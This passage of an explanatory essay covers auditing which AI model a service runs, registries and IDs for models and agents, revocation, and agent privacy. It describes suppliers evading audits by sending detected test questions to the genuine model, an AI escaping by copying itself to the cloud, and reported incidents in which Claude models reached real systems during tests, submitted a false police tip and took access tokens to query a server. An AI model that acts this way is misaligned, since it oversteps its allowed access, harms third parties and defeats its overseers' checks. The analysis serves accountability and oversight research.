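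To fix this, the auditor in Tian's LINEUP test sends the real conversation to the developer's own service four times and ranks the suspect reply among the four genuine ones. One round is weak evidence, because an honest reply would rank last of five a fifth of the time by chance. Over four rounds, which take 16 calls and cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet, the test caught 81% of substitutes with a 5.6% false alarm rate. The auditor has to collect the genuine replies at the same time as the suspect one. In an earlier run, with genuine replies collected two to four days late, the test rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations.

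A mid-conversation switch is a smaller risk for a hospital that summarises one record per query than for one whose doctors chat with the model. LINEUP also has the same privacy problem as reruns by the laboratory, because the model's developer receives the real conversations.

### How many alarms are true?

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 services, of which 2% are dishonest. The test flags 90% of dishonest services and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 dishonest services, but also 49 of the 980 honest ones. About three in four of the 67 flagged services are honest.

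The result depends heavily on how common cheating is:

| Dishonest services | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 40% | 360 | 30 | 92% |

An alarm about an anonymous reseller is therefore more likely to be correct than the same alarm about a large cloud company, assuming cheating is more common among resellers.

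The regulator could test the 67 suspects again. If the errors were independent, about 16 cheats but only two or three honest services would fail twice. But many false alarms have a lasting cause. For example, an honest service that drops a space from every answer will fail every time.

The supplier's system prompt can also cause lasting false alarms. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' system prompts lead text-based tests to flag honest services, and proposes comparing which tools a model uses instead. Miao and colleagues found that even small changes in settings can make an unchanged model fail, though some models are much more sensitive than others. The hospital should therefore ask for the supplier's system prompt and settings before the test and give the trusted copy the same ones.

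### What the answers can identify

The tests are most reliable at telling apart models from different developers. Tracing an unfamiliar model's origin is harder. Bruckner's method identified the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% for guessing. It could not distinguish Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, from a freely available Qwen model. But it also placed a model that Nvidia had built from Llama closer to Qwen, apparently because further training had hidden its origin.

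Versions within a family are often distinguishable too, if the auditor has trusted answers from each candidate. Miao and colleagues could separate the Claude and DeepSeek models they tested, while IRIS had trouble separating some closely related models. Within a single version, the tests can detect a departure from the reference but don't show whether quantization, fine-tuning, a system prompt or a formatting error caused it.

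Outsiders can't identify a registered model file from its answers, because files with different hashes can behave alike and the same file can behave differently under different system prompts. Miao and colleagues therefore describe their audit as a test of a service's behaviour, not of the weights behind it.

A pass is also weak evidence that the supplier is running the promised model if the supplier expects the test. Tian trained a simple program that recognised 98% of several common kinds of test question and mistook 1% of real requests for tests. A supplier could use it to send test questions to the promised model and everything else to a cheap one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a better one's fingerprint.

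A cheap weekly test is still worthwhile for the hospital, preferably with invented patient records that look like its normal queries. If the service fails the test even though the settings match, the hospital has grounds to demand an attestation or a rerun by the laboratory. The contract should give it the right to demand these, because the test result alone would be poor evidence in a dispute.

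## Would identifiers help when an AI system fails, misbehaves or is stolen?

Suppose the hospital's summaries start leaving out patients' allergies, and somebody also steals a copy of the model. In *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, Carlson expects component codes to help people refuse access to components they haven't approved, trace a failure to the component that caused it, and shut that component down. Codes can do part of each job among organisations that check them, but they do almost nothing about a stolen copy on a thief's own machines.

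### Refusing unapproved components

Marking a model as banned in the registry stops its use only where someone checks the registry and enforces the ban. A hospital can turn away a supplier whose attestation doesn't match the registry, and this works because the supplier wants the hospital's business. The ban doesn't stop a thief from running the model at home, because the thief doesn't need anyone's approval.

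A small stolen model fits on a memory stick and runs on a good laptop. The laptop isn't in any registry, and nobody sends it a challenge. The thief can also delete the configuration item, the on-board program that Carlson would have refuse activation.

A much larger model needs server GPUs, which the thief may have to rent, so a cloud company could check the buyer and the model. Carlson suggests a special token for buying server time, which would check whether the buyer complies with safety agreements and could flag requests that grow exponentially. The company could also compare the model's hash with a list of banned models, but the thief could easily evade this because a tiny change to the model gives it a new hash. Allowing only models on an approved list would block the altered file, but also the unsigned models that many lawful customers use. And if the thief rents a confidential virtual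 machine, the company can't see which model is inside.

Anyone can copy an openly published model without stealing it. If its developer later finds a dangerous flaw, they can use a registry to warn lawful users but can't recall the copies that people have saved. Carlson accepts this limit in a table of ways AI could go wrong, conceding that some cases have no solution, such as when the means of harm is already available. In the same table, Carlson relies on identity verification to deal with an AI that escapes by copying itself into the cloud. Verification would hinder the copy whenever it requested something from a service that checked identities, but not while it ran on a computer whose owner didn't check.

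Refusal works better against trade in stolen models. A reseller who can't show the developer's signed records would have to look for customers who don't ask for them, as sellers of fake medicines do on unauthorised websites. Approved users can also act for unapproved ones. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this to buying alcohol for a minor, which is hard to track or prevent.

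### Tracing a failure

If a laboratory finds a backdoor in a quantized model, a registry can list every registered service that loaded the file. A hospital using one of those services can then get a warning the same day. The list will have gaps where registrations are missing or incomplete, and most public models lack a reliable record of the models they were derived from.

Anthropic had no such list in 2026 when it searched its records for security tests in which Claude models had reached real systems. It began reviewing transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have accessed the internet, and found incidents dating back to April. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four cases occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. A register of test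 environments and their builders would not have revealed the first case, but it would have shown the company where to look next once it had found that case.

Identifiers also would not have explained why the models attacked real companies. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's first account, in which a misunderstanding with the partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models and environments had the same names in both accounts, and the added finding came from studying what the models did.

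In the hospital's case, identifiers would help investigators run an experiment. Suppose the supplier has recently changed the model file, the adapter, the system prompt, the filter and the list of tools. If the registry has exact versions of all five, investigators can rebuild the old system, the new system and every mixture, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If the fault affects one summary in 1,000, they need about 3,000 summaries from a faulty combination to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Testing all 32 combinations takes about 96,000 summaries, which a busy service might produce in a day.

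Suppose the fault appears only with the new model file. The supplier and other customers can then go back to the old one. But the registry lists the model, which consists of billions of numbers, as a single entry, and nothing in that entry explains why the model omits allergies. Carlson's promise that codes would help trace an AI's "moral failure" to a component therefore holds only in a narrow sense. Naming the faulty component would explain a lot in a system built from many small modules, but a language model is one component that contains nearly everything investigators want to understand.

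### Shutting a component down

Revocation marks an identifier or certificate in a record as no longer valid. The machine itself stops only if its software checks the record and shuts it down, or if the services it depends on refuse its requests. A thief will have removed the software that makes this check, so revocation works mainly on systems whose operators cooperate.

Carlson would let any party to a component's contract trigger a shutdown on detecting a breach. This makes it easy to stop a dangerous component, but also to stop a harmless one by mistake. If a contract has 20 parties and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the monthly chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If 14 of the 20 had to agree, independent mistakes would almost never cause a shutdown, but seven dishonest parties could keep a dangerous component running. A reasonable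 compromise would let any party order a pause of an hour or so and require a majority to extend it. During the pause, the hospital's doctors would have to read the records themselves.

The speed of revocation depends on how often relying parties check. Certificates that expire make this simpler, because the issuer can just decline to renew them. Carlson counts them among the "deadman switches" that stop a component unless somebody keeps approving it. If operators renew each certificate halfway through its life, the choice of lifetime has these effects:

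| Certificate lifetime | Longest a revoked component can keep a valid certificate | Registry outage that everyone can ride out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |

A faster shutdown therefore makes everyone more dependent on the registry. Each relying party needs a rule for whether to accept expired certificates during a longer outage. If it accepts them, the operator of a revoked model can keep running it by blocking the connection to the registry, but if it rejects them, anyone who can take the registry offline can stop every hospital's summaries at once. A bank might sensibly stop large transfers, while a hospital might keep using the summaries for a few hours with a warning on each one.

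The registry may also be wrong or misused. A hacker with its signing key could revoke all of a company's models, and a government could order the registry's operator to do the same to a foreign competitor. A transparency log would expose the revocation but wouldn't undo it. Providers of essential services would need a quick way to appeal and a second approved model ready to take over. Using a separate key for each region would limit the damage from a stolen key.

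Decentralisation reduces the danger of a captured registry but makes harmful software harder to stop. Carlson wants critical modules to run as decentralised applications, with no central point of control or failure. A criminal could use the same design to keep harmful software from being shut down. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency. An agent with its own money could rent computers in many places, so no single host could stop it by refusing to serve it.

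### Identifiers for agents

An agent is an AI system that acts with little supervision, for example by sending emails, filling in forms or buying things. Thousands of agents may run the same model at once, so the model's hash doesn't distinguish between them. One may be following a scammer's instructions and another may have read a web page with hidden commands, while the rest work properly.

Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each instance, which is roughly one user's conversation with a system. One part of the ID identifies the system and another identifies the instance. The ID can also contain or link to information such as safety documents, past incidents, and the IDs of agents that the instance created.

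In one example, a shopping agent malfunctions and floods online forums with messages. A forum can block the agent's access token, but the token doesn't identify the agent on other sites, so it can continue there. With IDs, all the forums can report the same instance to its deployer, the company that runs it. The deployer can then shut it down completely because the agent runs on the deployer's machines.

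In another example, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police could trace internet addresses instead, so IDs might only save time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues, however, that an internet address may not reliably identify an agent instance. A scammer who runs the agents privately can defeat either method more easily. Even a deployer's customer can copy the text of one conversation into a new one, which leaves no link between the two IDs.

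A service that receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the named author issued it, that it belongs to the agent presenting it, and that the author is trustworthy. Encryption and signatures establish the first two. For the third, Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to each output, using methods that already attach signed records to pictures and other media. This stops a stranger from using the ID, but a dishonest deployer could still attach it to another agent's output, so the service has to trust the deployer.

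### A ledger for agents

Some agents have no deployer that everyone trusts. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe a design for this situation, published in October. It uses a blockchain to tie together four sets of facts about an agent:

| Part | Example | How a service checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, version number | Compares the declared values with an approved list |
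| Behaviour | Response time, share of requests refused | Compares recent measurements with the agent's usual ones |
| Key | Identifier derived from the agent's public key | Sends a challenge for the agent to sign |
| Delegation | Permission from the owner to trade for 30 days | Looks up the permission and any revocation |

The key protects an agent against impostors, but the link to the model is much weaker. Owners keep their weights private, so a service can't hash them again while the agent runs. The design also leaves out trusted hardware so that it works on any machine. The design relies instead on the agent's behaviour changing when somebody swaps the model.

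In the worked example, a trading agent usually responds in about 200 milliseconds, and a difference of more than 45 milliseconds raises an alarm, so a response time of 280 would raise one but 230 would not. Ramil and colleagues prove that the system will detect any swap that pushes a measured quantity past its limit. They leave open how many real swaps would do that. An operator that swaps in a faster, cheaper model could add a delay to match the usual response time. The paper reports no test on real agents.

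Its treatment of revocation is more useful. The agent's owner, Alice, allows it to make trades of up to $50,000. Trades above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, before the blockchain carries them out. A revocation takes about 20 blocks, or four minutes, to become final. If Alice notices a problem five blocks after the agent submits one of these larger trades, her revocation becomes final about 25 blocks after the submission, while the trade is still waiting, so the trade fails.

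The wait protects Alice only if she revokes early enough. One step in the proof covers a revocation at any time during the wait, but a revocation at block 50 becomes final at block 70, after the trade can go through. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their example. With these figures, Alice has about 43 blocks, or eight and a half minutes, to revoke. Smaller trades don't have to wait at all. If the $50,000 limit applies to each trade and not to the total, an agent that trades $9,999 in every block could spend almost $200,000 before Alice's revocation becomes final.

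The contract can block trades that go through it, but it can't switch off the agent, which may have accounts elsewhere. It can also show which owner's key authorised the agent, but it can't make that owner pay more for the damage than whatever money was locked up in advance.

The design builds on work by standards bodies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standards for decentralised identifiers and for signed digital credentials, and updated the latter in May 2025. The OpenID Foundation has a protocol for issuing such credentials, which Ramil and colleagues would use to let people log in as usual and delegate authority to an agent. SPIFFE, an industry standard for cloud software, identifies the machine or program that is running but not the model's weights. A service can use these standards to check whose key it is dealing with, but the link between that key and a particular model has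 to be established separately.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test at Anthropic. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

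The tip claimed that the sender had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page described no suspect and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic reads the transcript as the model producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

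Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until then. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", found the tip in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached them.

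Suppose Anthropic's software had attached an ID to everything the model sent. The effect would have depended on what the website did with it:

- If the site ignored IDs, nothing would have changed.
- If the site recorded IDs, anyone who read the tip would have known that it came from a machine and not from a witness. But nobody read it.
- If the site rejected submissions with an AI's ID, the tip would have failed at once.
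- If the site sent an automatic receipt to the deployer, Anthropic could have learned about the tip that night, provided somebody was reading the receipts.

The last two would have been real improvements, and neither needs a blockchain, but they work only if the agent presents its ID. A tip line has to accept anonymous messages from frightened people, so it can't require everyone to identify themselves, and an agent without an ID looks like one of those people. An ID would have helped here because Anthropic wasn't trying to hide, but it would do little against someone who deliberately used an agent to send false tips.

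An ID also wouldn't have shortened the nine days between discovery and notification, because by then Anthropic knew which model had written to which site. In July, it lacked a check on the model's actions. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the company stopped the automated test when it found the tip. It later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

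Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another measure, a classifier that blocks a model in real time if it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The tip might not have triggered the classifier, since visiting websites was part of the task. A simpler rule against submitting forms on live sites would have stopped the tip before it left the company, without help from the police.

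The same investigation found a case where identifying the visitor might have mattered more. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. Such a token shows that the sender of a request has opened the page, but not whether the sender is a person or an agent. A server that required agent IDs could have limited the agent's queries, though the first fix would be to stop sending working tokens to every visitor.

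### Users' privacy and control of the registry

An agent that books appointments, buys medicine and answers letters reveals a great deal about its user. If it shows the same ID everywhere, companies can combine their records and follow the user from site to site, as they do with cookies. This works even if the ID contains no name, and Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify someone. The deployer may also keep a database linking each ID to an account, which hackers could steal or a government could demand.

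A deployer could reduce the tracking by giving the agent a different ID for each service and keeping the link between the IDs private. But then services couldn't tell that they were reporting the same faulty agent. Only the deployer could combine the reports, so the public would depend on it to do so honestly. This seems acceptable for ordinary shopping, with a court order required to connect an ID to a person. An agent that controls a power station might need to show its operator's identity from the start.

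Ledgers add a privacy problem because their entries are permanent. Under the design by Ramil and colleagues, agents would also have to disclose their behavior, including response times and decisions, so that others can check for swaps. The researchers warn that competitors could use these records to infer a trading strategy, and they suggest zero-knowledge proofs as a future solution.

Whoever issues the IDs gains power over the people who need them. If banks, shops and public offices all require an ID, losing it could keep a person's agent from doing many everyday tasks. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might rank users by their agents' records and unfairly deny some service. People who run a model on their own computer would be especially vulnerable because they have no deployer to issue an ID and might have to become a large company's customer to get one.

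Carlson argues that private, decentralised authorities are harder to corrupt than a central one. On a public blockchain, anyone who pays the fee can register an agent without a central authority's approval, but this also lets one person register thousands. Ramil and colleagues expect fees to make this prohibitively expensive but give no figure. In 2020, Lüthi and colleagues reported a cost of $0.15 per entry. At that price, 10,000 identities would cost $1,500, which wouldn't deter a serious fraudster.

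Services would then have to decide which of these identities to trust, and the largest services would in effect decide for everyone. Web browsers gained similar influence when they began warning users about sites without valid certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, helped small sites adapt by issuing certificates automatically. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for people who run their own agents.

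They also recommend limited experiments instead of a universal requirement, starting where agents can do the most damage, such as large payments and contact with people. Agents without an ID would still get access, but more slowly. For example, a telephone company could limit how many calls an unidentified agent makes in an hour, which would slow down a scammer with thousands of numbers to dial but barely affect someone whose agent is calling to book a table.
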